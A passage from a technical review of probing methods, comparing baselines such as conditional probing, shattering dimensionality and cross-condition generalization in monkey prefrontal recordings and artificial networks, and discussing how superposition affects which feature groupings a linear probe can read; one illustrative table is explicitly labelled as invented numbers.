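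The baseline can also be a simpler description of the whole text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least ten points. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) uses surface features as a baseline when testing for benchmark contamination.

Some baselines represent a rival hypothesis about what the network computes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave language models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, processes that move between unobserved states. It used linear probes to look for the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. A model that tracked only next-token probabilities might pass this test, so the study subtracted what those probabilities could explain. The remainder matched theoretical predictions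 across the 40 processes. It was zero, as expected, for one process in which beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent.

Subtracting a baseline score can hide information, however. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". A probe on that layer would do worse than one on word embeddings, because most words are unambiguous, and the difference would be negative. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the embedding B to both probes:

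score = performance on [B; R] − performance on [B; 0]

The first probe receives the embedding and the activation side by side, and the second receives the embedding with zeros in place of the activation. The activation then only has to add information that is missing from the embedding.

Hewitt and colleagues used this method to revisit the comparison between ELMo's layers. For coarse part-of-speech tags, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Most of the information layer 2 had lost was already in the embeddings, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity distorted the original comparison. But layer 1 remained slightly ahead, so conditional probing did not reproduce the reversal Hewitt and Liang found with selectivity.

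### The same probe under each comparison

Suppose a linear probe predicts tense with 95% accuracy from the activation at the verb in Llama 3.1 8B. This result and the others in this table are invented.

| Comparison | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each verb form | 95% | Memorizing verb forms could explain the accuracy |
| Online code | 319 bits for tense, 474 for random labels | Tense takes fewer examples to learn |
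| Control function, with the best available probes | 0.30 bits of uncertainty given the word, 0.20 given the activation | Context supplies at least some information about tense |
| Untrained network | 85% | Training the network adds 10 points |
| Verb's embedding alone | 91% | The activation is 4 points better than the embedding |
| Conditional probing | 91% with the embedding, 97% with both | The activation adds 6 points to the embedding |

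The activation contains something that the verb's embedding lacks, perhaps the tense of forms such as "put" and "read", which are spelled the same in past and present. An experimenter who looked only at selectivity, which is zero, might discard this result. The six points from conditional probing are the best evidence that the network has made tense in context linearly readable, but the effect is much smaller than one might infer from the 95% accuracy.

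The online code does not show where that structure came from. A probe may learn tense quickly because past-tense verbs already have similar embeddings, in which case the later layers only had to preserve that similarity. To test this explanation, one can also calculate the codelength for the embeddings and the untrained network, as Voita and Titov did for ELMo.

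## Shattering dimensionality: how many dichotomies a linear decoder can read

Control tasks and untrained networks help experimenters discount what a linear classifier can read from almost any high-dimensional activations. Neuroscientists see this readability as an advantage and measure it with shattering dimensionality (SD), which expresses how many dichotomies of the conditions a linear decoder (their usual name for a linear probe) can read.

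### Two definitions and a procedure

The first definition comes from a 2013 analysis of recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. There are 2^c ways to give each of c conditions one of two labels. If a linear decoder can implement N_c of them on held-out trials, the dimensionality is

d = log₂ N_c

The maximum is d = c, when the decoder can implement every labeling.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, defined shattering dimensionality (SD) as the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all balanced dichotomies, where chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. A dichotomy decoded at 70% raises this average a little, whereas counting decodable dichotomies requires deciding whether 70% is good enough.

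To measure SD for eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Collect many trials of each condition. They required at least 15 suitable trials per condition from every neuron.
2. Set aside five trials of each condition for testing.
3. List the 35 balanced dichotomies.
4. For each dichotomy, train a linear support vector machine to tell the two groups apart, and measure its accuracy on the test trials.
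5. Repeat with new random splits, 1,000 times in their case, and average the results for each dichotomy.
6. Average over the 35 dichotomies.

To get N_c instead, one would test unbalanced labelings too and count those the decoder can implement.

A dichotomy that matches no named variable works like Hewitt and Liang's control task, with conditions in place of word types, because every condition appears in both the training and test trials.

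Scores from different papers may not be comparable because papers can define SD differently. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* defines it as the average accuracy over the six possible pairs of four conditions. A hyperplane can separate any two distinct points, so without noise this score would always be 1, whereas the average over balanced dichotomies can be lower.

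### Four conditions on a square

Suppose an animal sees red or blue circles and triangles. One neuron's firing rate depends only on shape and another's only on color. After rescaling, the average responses to the four conditions are the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Four conditions have three balanced dichotomies. One groups the conditions by shape and another by color, and in both cases a straight line can separate the two groups. The third, exclusive-or (XOR), groups red circles with blue triangles and blue circles with red triangles.

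No line can separate the XOR groups. A linear decoder gives the corner (x, y) the score w₁x + w₂y + b. The scores of two opposite corners add up to 2b, because their coordinates cancel. To separate the groups, the decoder would need a positive sum for one pair and a negative sum for the other, but both sums equal 2b.

Logistic regression gets about 50% accuracy on XOR, so the SD of a noiseless square is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83.

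Adding a third neuron, whose response is h for one pair of opposite corners and −h for the other, raises the first pair above the plane and lowers the second pair below it. That plane then separates the XOR groups with a margin of h. Without noise, any h above zero makes all three dichotomies separable.

### Eight conditions on a cube

If the shapes can also be large or small, and a third neuron responds only to size, the eight conditions form a cube. A plane can separate just seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies:

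- three that group the conditions by color, shape or size, and
- four majority rules, which group a corner with its three neighbors. One example is the set of objects with at least two of the properties red, circular and large.

In 27 of the other 28 dichotomies, each group contains a pair of diagonally opposite corners. Both pairs have the cube's center as their midpoint, so the center would have to lie on both sides of any separating plane. The last dichotomy is parity, which groups objects by whether they have an odd or even number of the three properties. Each group forms a tetrahedron that contains the center, so no plane can separate the two groups.

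A decoder can still be partly right about a dichotomy that it cannot separate. With small, symmetric noise, logistic regression gets 75% accuracy on 24 of the 28, and 50% on parity and the three XORs of two variables. The SD of a nearly noiseless cube is therefore

(7 × 1 + 24 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.5)/35 ≈ 0.77

The same calculation gives 0.63 if the neurons encode only one of the three variables and 0.70 if they encode two. An SD well above chance, such as 0.63, may therefore reflect a single variable.

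Neurons that respond to combinations of variables move the corners into additional dimensions. In the table, each new neuron's response is proportional to the product of the named variables, each coded as +1 or −1.

| Neurons | Dimensions | Separable balanced dichotomies |
|---|---|---|
| Color, shape and size only | 3 | 7 of 35 |
| Add color × shape | 4 | 16 of 35 |
| Add color × size | 5 | 25 of 35 |
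| Add shape × size | 6 | 34 of 35 |
| Add color × shape × size | 7 | 35 of 35 |

With the color × shape neuron, the four combinations of color and shape no longer lie in a plane, so a linear decoder can score each one independently. With both the color × shape and color × size neurons, it can divide red objects with one line and blue objects with an unrelated line. In six dimensions, parity is the only dichotomy it cannot separate.

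Moving the cube's corners within the original three dimensions helps less. A plane can separate 104 of the 256 labelings of the corners, counting unbalanced ones, and moving the corners can raise this only to Cover's limit of 128. The 2013 formula gives the cube a dimensionality of log₂ 104, or about 6.7, although its corners span only three dimensions. The formula was intended for larger numbers of conditions, and with few of them the result should not be read as a number of coordinate axes.

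### Why the mixing must be nonlinear

A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds with a weighted sum, such as twice the shape value plus three times the color value. Adding such neurons can rotate or stretch the square, but its corners remain in a plane. Any weighted sum of their responses is still a constant plus a multiple of x and a multiple of y, so the argument against separating XOR applies even to a million neurons.

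Nonlinear mixed selectivity removes this restriction. For example, no sum of a color response and a shape response can reproduce the response of a neuron that fires only for red triangles. The nonlinear responses must also be diverse, because a thousand copies of the same neuron add only one dimension.

High dimensionality can also arise without a disorderly mixture. If eight neurons each fired for a different single condition, a decoder could read all 35 dichotomies by assigning each neuron a positive or negative weight. The 2013 analysis checked for this by measuring how sparse the recorded responses were. Most neurons responded to many conditions, and the sparsest ones were not a major source of the high dimensionality.

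The need for nonlinear mixing also depends on the readout being linear. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* points out that a nonlinear decoder can compute XOR from neurons that each respond to a single variable, and that the brain has mechanisms that might do this. SD measures what one simple readout neuron could do, so it may underestimate what a downstream circuit could.

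### Twenty-four conditions in the prefrontal cortex

The 2013 analysis used 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects in succession and had to remember them and their order. In one block of trials, the monkey then had to recognize the sequence when it appeared again. In another, the monkey saw three objects and had to look at the original two in the correct order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two types of memory test gave 24 conditions.

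The researchers measured dimensionality during the delay after the second object, when the animal had to hold both objects in memory. As they included more neurons, the number of labelings a linear decoder could read rose toward its maximum of 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, which corresponds to d = 24. To extend the curve beyond the 237 recorded neurons, they created additional ones by exchanging object identities in the recorded responses, after checking that this did not add artificial dimensions. For comparison, they simulated equally noisy neurons that each encoded only one aspect of the task. The dimensionality of these simulated responses stayed below 8, so they supported fewer than 256 labelings.

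The population could encode a variable even when individual neurons were uninformative about it. The researchers added noise that equalized each neuron's average response across the two types of memory test but preserved the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still read the type of test from the population, and its accuracy increased with the number of objects the monkey had to remember.

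Dimensionality was also related to behavior. In the recall test, which had 12 conditions, the monkeys made enough errors for the researchers to compare correct and error trials. Across 121 neurons, dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could still identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them.

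The researchers removed the linear and nonlinear components of the neural responses in turn to find out which had changed. Dimensionality still differed between correct and error trials without the linear component, but the difference was no longer significant without the nonlinear one. This supports their hypothesis that the monkeys erred when nonlinear mixing broke down. But the evidence is correlational, and something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have disrupted both the mixing and the monkeys' performance.

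### Generalizing to conditions left out of training

A high SD means a decoder can learn almost any grouping after seeing examples of every condition. It doesn't show whether the decoder could decode a variable such as color in a condition it has not seen. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) measures this by leaving whole conditions out of training.

On the square, an experimenter could train a decoder to tell red from blue using only circles, then test it on triangles. For eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained on three conditions from each side of a dichotomy and tested on the remaining two. CCGP is the accuracy averaged over all 16 ways to choose the two test conditions. They call a variable "abstract" if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be if the conditions were at random locations.

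Random locations are a stricter comparison than shuffled trial labels, which make everything undecodable. With enough neurons, randomly placed conditions are in general position, so their SD is high. Their CCGP is at chance, because the direction from blue circles to red circles is unrelated to the direction from blue triangles to red triangles. If the neurons encode only color, CCGP for color is perfect and SD is low.

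High SD and high CCGP can still occur together, as the square with displaced corners shows. Suppose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and the decoder has enough training trials to find the best hyperplane. The displacement h then has these effects:

| Displacement h | Color or shape | XOR | SD | CCGP for color or shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 0.82 | 98% |
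| 0.25 | 98% | 69% | 0.88 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 84% | 0.93 | 91% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 93% | 0.96 | 76% |
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 0.98 | 50% |

At h = 0.5, the decoder reads XOR with 84% accuracy, and CCGP has fallen by only seven points. A decoder trained to recognize color from circles alone gives some weight to the third neuron, because it differs between red and blue circles. For triangles, that neuron differs in the opposite direction, so it pushes the decoder toward the wrong color. When h is small, the color neuron outweighs this error. At h = 1, the two contributions cancel exactly, and the four conditions form a regular tetrahedron, in which no dichotomy is privileged.

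Bernardi and colleagues found a wide range of such distortions in simulations. They also used a parallelism score, the average cosine of the angles between a variable's coding directions in different conditions. For the displaced square, this score is (1 − h²)/(1 + h²), which is 0.6 at h = 0.5. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* similarly describes recorded neurons as having a linear code plus a nonlinear one. Its model closely predicted how well a value decoder trained on options on one side of a screen would perform on the other side.

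### Context, value and action in three brain areas

Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey held down a button, saw one of four images and then had to release the button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action changed for all four images and the reward changed for two of them, without any signal. Each set of rules was a context, so the four images made eight conditions, one for each combination of context, value (reward or no reward) and action.

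The monkeys seemed to understand that the rules changed together. After experiencing the new rule for one image, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the change.

The first analysis covered 900 milliseconds that ended just after the image appeared, before the neurons could respond to it, so the conditions were those of the previous trial. The second covered the next 900 milliseconds. For the first period, the table also shows how much decoding of context fell when the monkeys made errors, with standard deviations.

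| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 629 | 414 | 335 |
| SD, first period | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| SD, second period | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Fall in CCGP on errors | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.065 ± 0.031 |
| Fall in ordinary accuracy on errors | 0.069 ± 0.108 | 0.063 ± 0.090 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

Nearly all 35 dichotomies were decodable in each area, but few had above-chance cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). In the first period, CCGP was above chance for context and value in all three areas, and for action only in the two frontal areas.

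Ordinary decoding accuracy and CCGP differed most clearly for context in the second period, when a decoder trained on all conditions identified context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex during the first period, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, but CCGP was about 0.8. Ordinary decoding alone would have suggested that the two areas represented context in much the same way.

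The SD values from the first period are hard to interpret alone, because a noiseless cube would score 0.77, more than any of the three areas scored. So Bernardi and colleagues simulated noisy responses with the eight conditions at the corners of a box. They adjusted the box's side lengths to reproduce the observed CCGP for context, value and action. For each area, all 100 simulations had a lower SD than the recordings. This is good evidence that the neurons encoded combinations of the three variables as well as the variables themselves. In the second period the recorded values were above 0.77, so a box would be an unlikely explanation even without noise.

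The results on error trials are weaker evidence that CCGP matters for behavior. CCGP fell significantly in all three areas and ordinary accuracy did not, which Bernardi and colleagues present as a contrast. But in the two frontal areas the average falls were almost equal. The fall in ordinary accuracy had about three times the standard deviation, so the data can't rule out that it was at least as large as the fall in CCGP.

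*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista et al., 2024) reports another link between representational geometry and behavior. Two monkeys used a visual cue to decide whether to repeat their previous choice or switch, and they were equally accurate. In one monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a decoder could read the rule while the cue was visible, but CCGP was at chance for the rule and high for the cue's shape. In the other monkey, CCGP was highest for the rule. This difference led the researchers to re-examine the behavior, and they found that the monkeys also had different patterns of reaction times. With only two animals, the match could be a coincidence, although artificial networks trained on the task showed a similar association.

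### Readable dichotomies in a digit network

Bernardi and colleagues also measured SD in an artificial network, which they trained on images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether the digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and each digit was one condition.

In the second hidden layer, SD was 0.96. It would have been 0.70 if the layer had encoded only the two trained variables, as the four corners of a square. A decoder could therefore read groupings that the network was not trained to output, such as 1, 2, 5 and 8 against the rest. Only the two trained dichotomies had a CCGP significantly above chance.

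An experimenter who did not know the network's two training tasks could have identified them from CCGP but not from decoding accuracy. A linear decoder could also read the other 33 dichotomies, although the training objective did not require this, perhaps simply because differences remained between the digits.

The 35 scores from such an experiment are not independent. Two dichotomies can agree on six of eight conditions, so a decoder that reads one will also label 75% of the conditions correctly for the other. For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues advise against using the other dichotomies' scores as a null distribution for the dichotomy of interest, and they compared CCGP with simulated random geometries instead.

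### Dimensionality can fall with learning

The monkeys in these experiments had mastered their tasks before the recordings began, but Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from the first training session onwards. Two monkeys saw a colored stimulus, blue or green, followed by a square or a diamond. Blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond predicted a reward, and the other combinations did not, so reward depended on the XOR of color and shape. The shapes were also either narrow or broad, but width did not affect the reward. The three variables made eight conditions.

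The researchers divided the sessions into four stages and recorded 376 neurons, with a new sample in each session. Early in learning, a decoder could read color, shape and their XOR. By the last stage, accuracy for color, shape and width had fallen significantly, while accuracy for XOR remained stable. Average accuracy over the 35 dichotomies also fell (one-sided p = 0.01). Decoders trained on XOR in some conditions became better at predicting it in others.

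A representation that encoded only the reward rule would place all eight conditions at two points and have an SD of 0.63. The neurons' responses moved toward this structure but did not reach it. XOR is a nonlinear combination of color and shape, but once neurons respond to it directly, a linear decoder can read it from one dimension. Linear decoding of a nonlinear rule therefore does not require high dimensionality.

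In this experiment, XOR may have been easy to decode because the monkeys expected a reward or prepared to move. Wójcik and colleagues tested this by introducing pink and khaki, which followed the same rules as blue and green. They measured responses to the color before the shape appeared, when the animals could not yet predict the reward. Accuracy averaged over the three balanced dichotomies of the four colors fell again. A decoder trained to identify the rule from one pair of colors became better at identifying it from the other.

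These results seem to conflict with the 2013 analysis, in which lower dimensionality accompanied errors. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the training method explains the difference. Their animals encountered the whole task from the first day, and width was never relevant. In many other experiments, animals learn a task in parts or alternate between rules, so information that is irrelevant now may soon be needed. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study varied the training method. The studies also differ because the 2013 analysis compared correct and error trials in trained animals, whereas Wójcik and colleagues compared different weeks of training.

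Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, make an apparently opposite prediction, that the best representation has fewer dimensions early in learning than late. They derive the average error E of a simple linear readout, over many tasks that depend on the same underlying variables:

E = (1/π) arctan √(π/(2pc²D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1)

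Here p is the number of training examples, c measures how strongly neurons are correlated with the variables, and D is the participation ratio. The factor f is higher when different variables have separate coding directions, and s is higher when noise lies mostly outside those directions. With few examples, the first term dominates, so strong correlations and high dimensionality reduce the error. With many examples, that term vanishes, but the others remain. If f = 1 and s = 0.5, for instance, the error cannot fall below 30%.

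For a given c, f and s, more dimensions always help. The best representation has fewer dimensions early on because strong correlations matter more then, and there is a tradeoff between dimensionality and strong correlations. In this theory, which covers many tasks at once, "early" means that the readout has seen few examples. Wójcik and colleagues studied weeks of training on a single rule, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

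### When almost every score is at the maximum

Eight conditions can vary in at most seven dimensions relative to one another. With the last neuron added to the cube, a hyperplane could separate each of the 35 balanced dichotomies, so an eighth dimension would not make any more of them separable. The averages of eight conditions in a language model's layer with 4,096 dimensions will therefore almost always be completely separable, unless some of them coincide or they vary in fewer than seven dimensions. Without noise, a layer of seven dimensions and one of 4,096 would both have an SD of 1.

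When there is noise, the score depends on how far apart the conditions are relative to it. Suppose the eight averages lie at distance a from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. The best decoder then has the same accuracy on all 35 dichotomies, Φ(a/(σ√8)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The SD is 0.64 if a = σ, 0.86 if a = 3σ and 0.98 if a = 6σ, although the averages are arranged in the same way in all three cases. A change in SD between two layers, or between two stages of training, may therefore reflect only a change in the noise relative to the distances.

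The number of separable labelings also depends on the direction of the noise. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) considers the extreme case in which each condition's cloud extends without limit in its own set of D directions. P such clouds in N dimensions have as many separable labelings as P points in N − PD dimensions. With eight conditions in 4,096 dimensions, noise in 511 directions per condition would leave eight dimensions, enough to separate every labeling, while noise in 512 directions would leave none. Real clouds are finite, so they fall between this case and single points.

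Directions with little variance can contribute to shattering dimensionality (SD) if they also contain little noise. Bernardi and colleagues found that SD could be high when a few principal components described the averages well, particularly before the image appeared. SD and the participation ratio can therefore rank the same two representations differently.

In a language model, the noise is the variation between sentences within a condition, so the experimenter controls it. If the sentences in each condition all follow one template, the clouds of activations will be small and shattering dimensionality (SD) will be high. If the sentences vary in topic, length and vocabulary, SD may be much lower in the same layer.

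The choice of conditions affects SD in a similar way. Eight sentences on unrelated topics will usually have average activations further apart than eight versions of one sentence that differ in tense, number and polarity. An experimenter comparing two layers or two models by SD should therefore use the same sentences for both.

Adding conditions makes the maximum harder to reach, but testing every dichotomy quickly becomes impractical. Twenty-four conditions already have 1,352,078 balanced dichotomies, so the experimenter has to sample them. Yet a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can separate every labeling of up to 4,097 points, far more than 24.

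## How superposition makes arbitrary groupings readable

Twenty-four conditions are few for a space of 4,096 dimensions, but a language model probably distinguishes more concepts than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores them along nearly perpendicular directions. If each condition is a concept with its own direction, a linear probe can read almost any grouping of a thousand such conditions. Superposition does not make any additional groupings readable when the conditions are combinations of a few factors.

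### Features, directions and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word "feature" for an interpretable property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout in an image. In a linear representation, each feature i has a direction vᵢ, and the activation is

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x_m v_m

where xᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so if m is larger than d, some of them overlap. If every vᵢ has length 1, a readout along vᵢ gives

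vᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.0156, and when there are many directions, no arrangement can make the typical overlap much smaller. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a lower bound on the total squared overlap. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0156. Interference from this overlap does less harm if features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs, because absent features do not interfere.

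Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks exploit this. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and reconstruct the list. The last step was a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, a network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. With sparser features, the network stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition. The ReLU helps because it removes all negative interference when only one feature is active, and a negative offset can also remove small positive interference. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

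In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Shi and colleagues distinguish features in linear superposition, whose values a linear decoder can recover, from those that need a nonlinear decoder. In one example, two yes-or-no features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, so h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present. As the features become rarer, the share of variance this decoder explains approaches 100%, while the best linear decoder explains only half. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score does not show that a feature is absent. This applies to probes that predict a feature's value, but a probe that only classifies whether the first feature is present can use a threshold of h = ½ and make no more errors than the ReLU decoder.

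### One direction for each concept

Suppose a network gives each of m concepts, such as m different nouns, a random direction of length 1, and each input activates one of them. An experimenter tosses a coin for each concept to give it a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A simple probe for these labels is the label-weighted sum of the directions:

w = y₁v₁ + y₂v₂ + … + y_m v_m

For an input with concept i, the score w·vᵢ should have the same sign as yᵢ. Multiplying the two gives

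yᵢ(w·vᵢ) = 1 + Σ yᵢyⱼ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The 1 comes from the concept's own direction. Each of the other m − 1 terms has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d, so their sum is roughly normal with variance m/d. The probe makes an error when this sum is below −1, which happens with probability

error ≈ Q(√(d/m))

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. In 4,096 dimensions, the error rate is about 2.3% for 1,024 concepts, 16% for 4,096 and 24% for 8,192.

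A trained probe can do better than this sum. Cover's limits allow it to fit every labeling of up to 4,097 concepts, or half the labelings of 8,194. A linear probe could solve Hewitt and Liang's control task in this way if the activations contained a direction for each word.

The vector w does not correspond to any one feature. With 1,024 concepts, the cosine between w and each concept's direction has magnitude about 1/32, only twice what one would expect for an unrelated direction. The same calculation would apply if an experimenter had chosen the labels to match a word such as "living", so w could be a sum over a thousand nouns in a network that has no direction for living things in general.

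### Adding other active features

Real activations contain more than one feature at a time. Suppose each input also activates k − 1 unlabeled features from a large pool, such as the sentence's topic and tone. Each adds its overlap with w to the score. The squared length of w is about m, so each overlap has a variance of about m/d, the same as the interference among the labeled concepts. With k active features in total, the noise variance is therefore about km/d and the error rate is about Q(√(d/(km))). The table gives error rates for 4,096 dimensions.

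| Labeled concepts | 1 active feature | 10 active features | 100 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 0.01% | 2.1% | 26% |
| 1,024 | 2.3% | 26% | 42% |
| 4,096 | 16% | 38% | 46% |

If the other active features are also in the labeled set, each one adds its own label to the probe's score, so the score is close to the sum of all the active labels.

Training helps less once there are background features. It could produce a w for which w·vᵢ equals yᵢ for all 1,024 concepts, which would remove the interference among them. But w would then be about 15% longer and pick up more of the background. With ten active features, the probe's error rate would be 28%, slightly worse than the 26% of the simple sum. Cover's formula doesn't include margins, so it overstates what a probe can read from such activations.

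Small groups remain easy to read. Suppose a network stores a million features in 4,096 dimensions and ten are active on each input. To detect whether any of ten chosen features is present, a probe can add their directions and check whether the score is above ½. The noise variance is about 10 × 10/4,096, and the error rate is about 0.07%. A probe can read almost any of the roughly 3 × 10⁵³ possible groups of ten features, although hardly any of them has a name. If the network used only perpendicular directions, it could store 4,096 features, which would form about 4 × 10²⁹ such groups. Superposition thus makes more arbitrary groupings readable mainly by giving more concepts their own direction.

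### Reading one feature or all of them

Recent theory has mostly considered the harder task of reading every feature at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover each feature's value from the activation. They prove that linear accessibility is more demanding, although researchers often treat the two as the same claim.

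Garg and colleagues require a fixed set of linear probes to recover all m features to within an error ε, on every possible input with at most k active features. In the worst case, the active features' overlaps with a probe all have the same sign and add up, so each overlap must be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions meet this condition if the number of dimensions d is proportional to k² log m, and Garg and colleagues show that no other choice of directions and probes can do much better. Nonlinear methods need only about k log(m/k) dimensions. The near-quadratic requirement also applies when the probes only have to classify yes-or-no features, and adding an offset and a ReLU to the probes does not remove it.

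On a typical input, however, overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows with √k instead of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, uses this to show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough with high probability for any given set of active features. With no other noise, the bound is about 1,530 dimensions for a million features with ten active, an error tolerance of ½ and a 1% chance of failure.

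Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, apply the worst-case theory to a million concepts with 100 active at once. They calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs about 20,000, far more than the 4,096 of a typical transformer. They set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1 for both figures, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate.

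The gap also matters less to an experimenter who trains a single probe. With 100 active features, a probe along one feature's direction has an interference variance of 100/4,096 and misclassifies about 0.07% of typical inputs. A million such probes would make around 700 errors on each input. A linear probe for one property can therefore work well even when no set of linear probes could recover all the network's features at once.

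Barin-Pacela and colleagues also describe how a single probe can fail. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Training can adjust the probe's weights to cancel the interference in the combinations it has seen. The probe can then be perfect on its training distribution but misclassify inputs that contain features 1 and 3 together. This can happen because a boundary that is flat in the space of feature values may have no flat counterpart in the smaller activation space.

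### Combinations of a few factors

The conditions in many experiments are combinations of factors, such as the eight combinations of tense, language and subject number. Suppose the network adds one vector for each factor, so that the average activation of a condition is

c + s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + s₃u₃

where each s is +1 or −1, the u's are the factors' directions and c is a constant. The eight averages are the corners of a parallelepiped, which is a stretched and slanted cube.

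A linear decoder still cannot read the exclusive-or (XOR) of tense and language. For either subject number, the four combinations of tense and language form a parallelogram, whose diagonals share a midpoint just as the square's do. This holds for any angles between the u's and any number of dimensions. As long as no u is a linear combination of the others, a linear decoder can read the same seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies as it can for the cube.

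Superposition can make the three directions overlap with one another and with those of a million other features. Overlap among the three only changes the parallelepiped's shape. Overlap with the other features adds noise, which tends to lower shattering dimensionality (SD). By the theorem of Wei and colleagues, rotating the activations or applying any other one-to-one linear map doesn't raise SD either. A map that merges some directions can reduce separability but not increase it, because any hyperplane that separates the groups afterwards corresponds to one that separated them before.

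The difference between adding factor vectors and giving each combination its own direction is greatest when there are many conditions. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which can be split into two labeled classes in roughly 10³⁰⁸ ways. If each combination had its own direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, a hyperplane could separate the classes for any of these labelings. If the network instead adds ten factor vectors, the combinations span only ten dimensions, and by Cover's formula fewer than 10²⁴ of the labelings are separable.

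More groupings become readable when the network computes a nonlinear feature and gives it a direction. One conjunction is enough for XOR. Let a be 1 when s₁ and s₂ are both +1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1), and then

s₁s₂ = 4a − s₁ − s₂ − 1

The right-hand side is a weighted sum, so a linear probe that can read a, s₁ and s₂ can also read XOR. Wei and colleagues give conditions under which nonlinear activation functions such as ReLU improve separability, but note that these functions can also undo an existing separation.

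A network may be able to store many conjunctions in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarizes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that alternates layers computing conjunctions with layers that correct the interference. With d activation dimensions, this construction can emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 260,000 when d is 4,096. The result shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Superposition can therefore raise SD indirectly, by making room for conjunctions the network has computed. Small experiments don't need this extra room, since even the 4,096 combinations of twelve factors vary in at most 4,095 dimensions.

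### How superposition differs from mixed selectivity

Superposition and mixed selectivity can both make a neuron respond to several unrelated things, but they are different properties. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features, each stored on its own neuron. Rotating the activations by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features. The neurons then have what neuroscientists call linear mixed selectivity, but there is no superposition, because the feature directions are still perpendicular.

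| | What it describes | Must feature directions overlap? | Does it make XOR readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | More features than dimensions | Yes | Only if some features are nonlinear combinations |
| Linear mixed selectivity | Neurons that add up responses to several variables | No | No |
| Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Neurons whose response to a combination is not a sum | No | Yes, if the responses are diverse enough |

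Superposition implies that neurons mix features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

The two also have opposite effects on how well a code withstands noise. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes in which each neuron responds to one particular combination of O feature values. With K features, the squared distance between the two most similar responses, relative to the total squared firing rate, is 2O/K. For three yes-or-no features, this gives:

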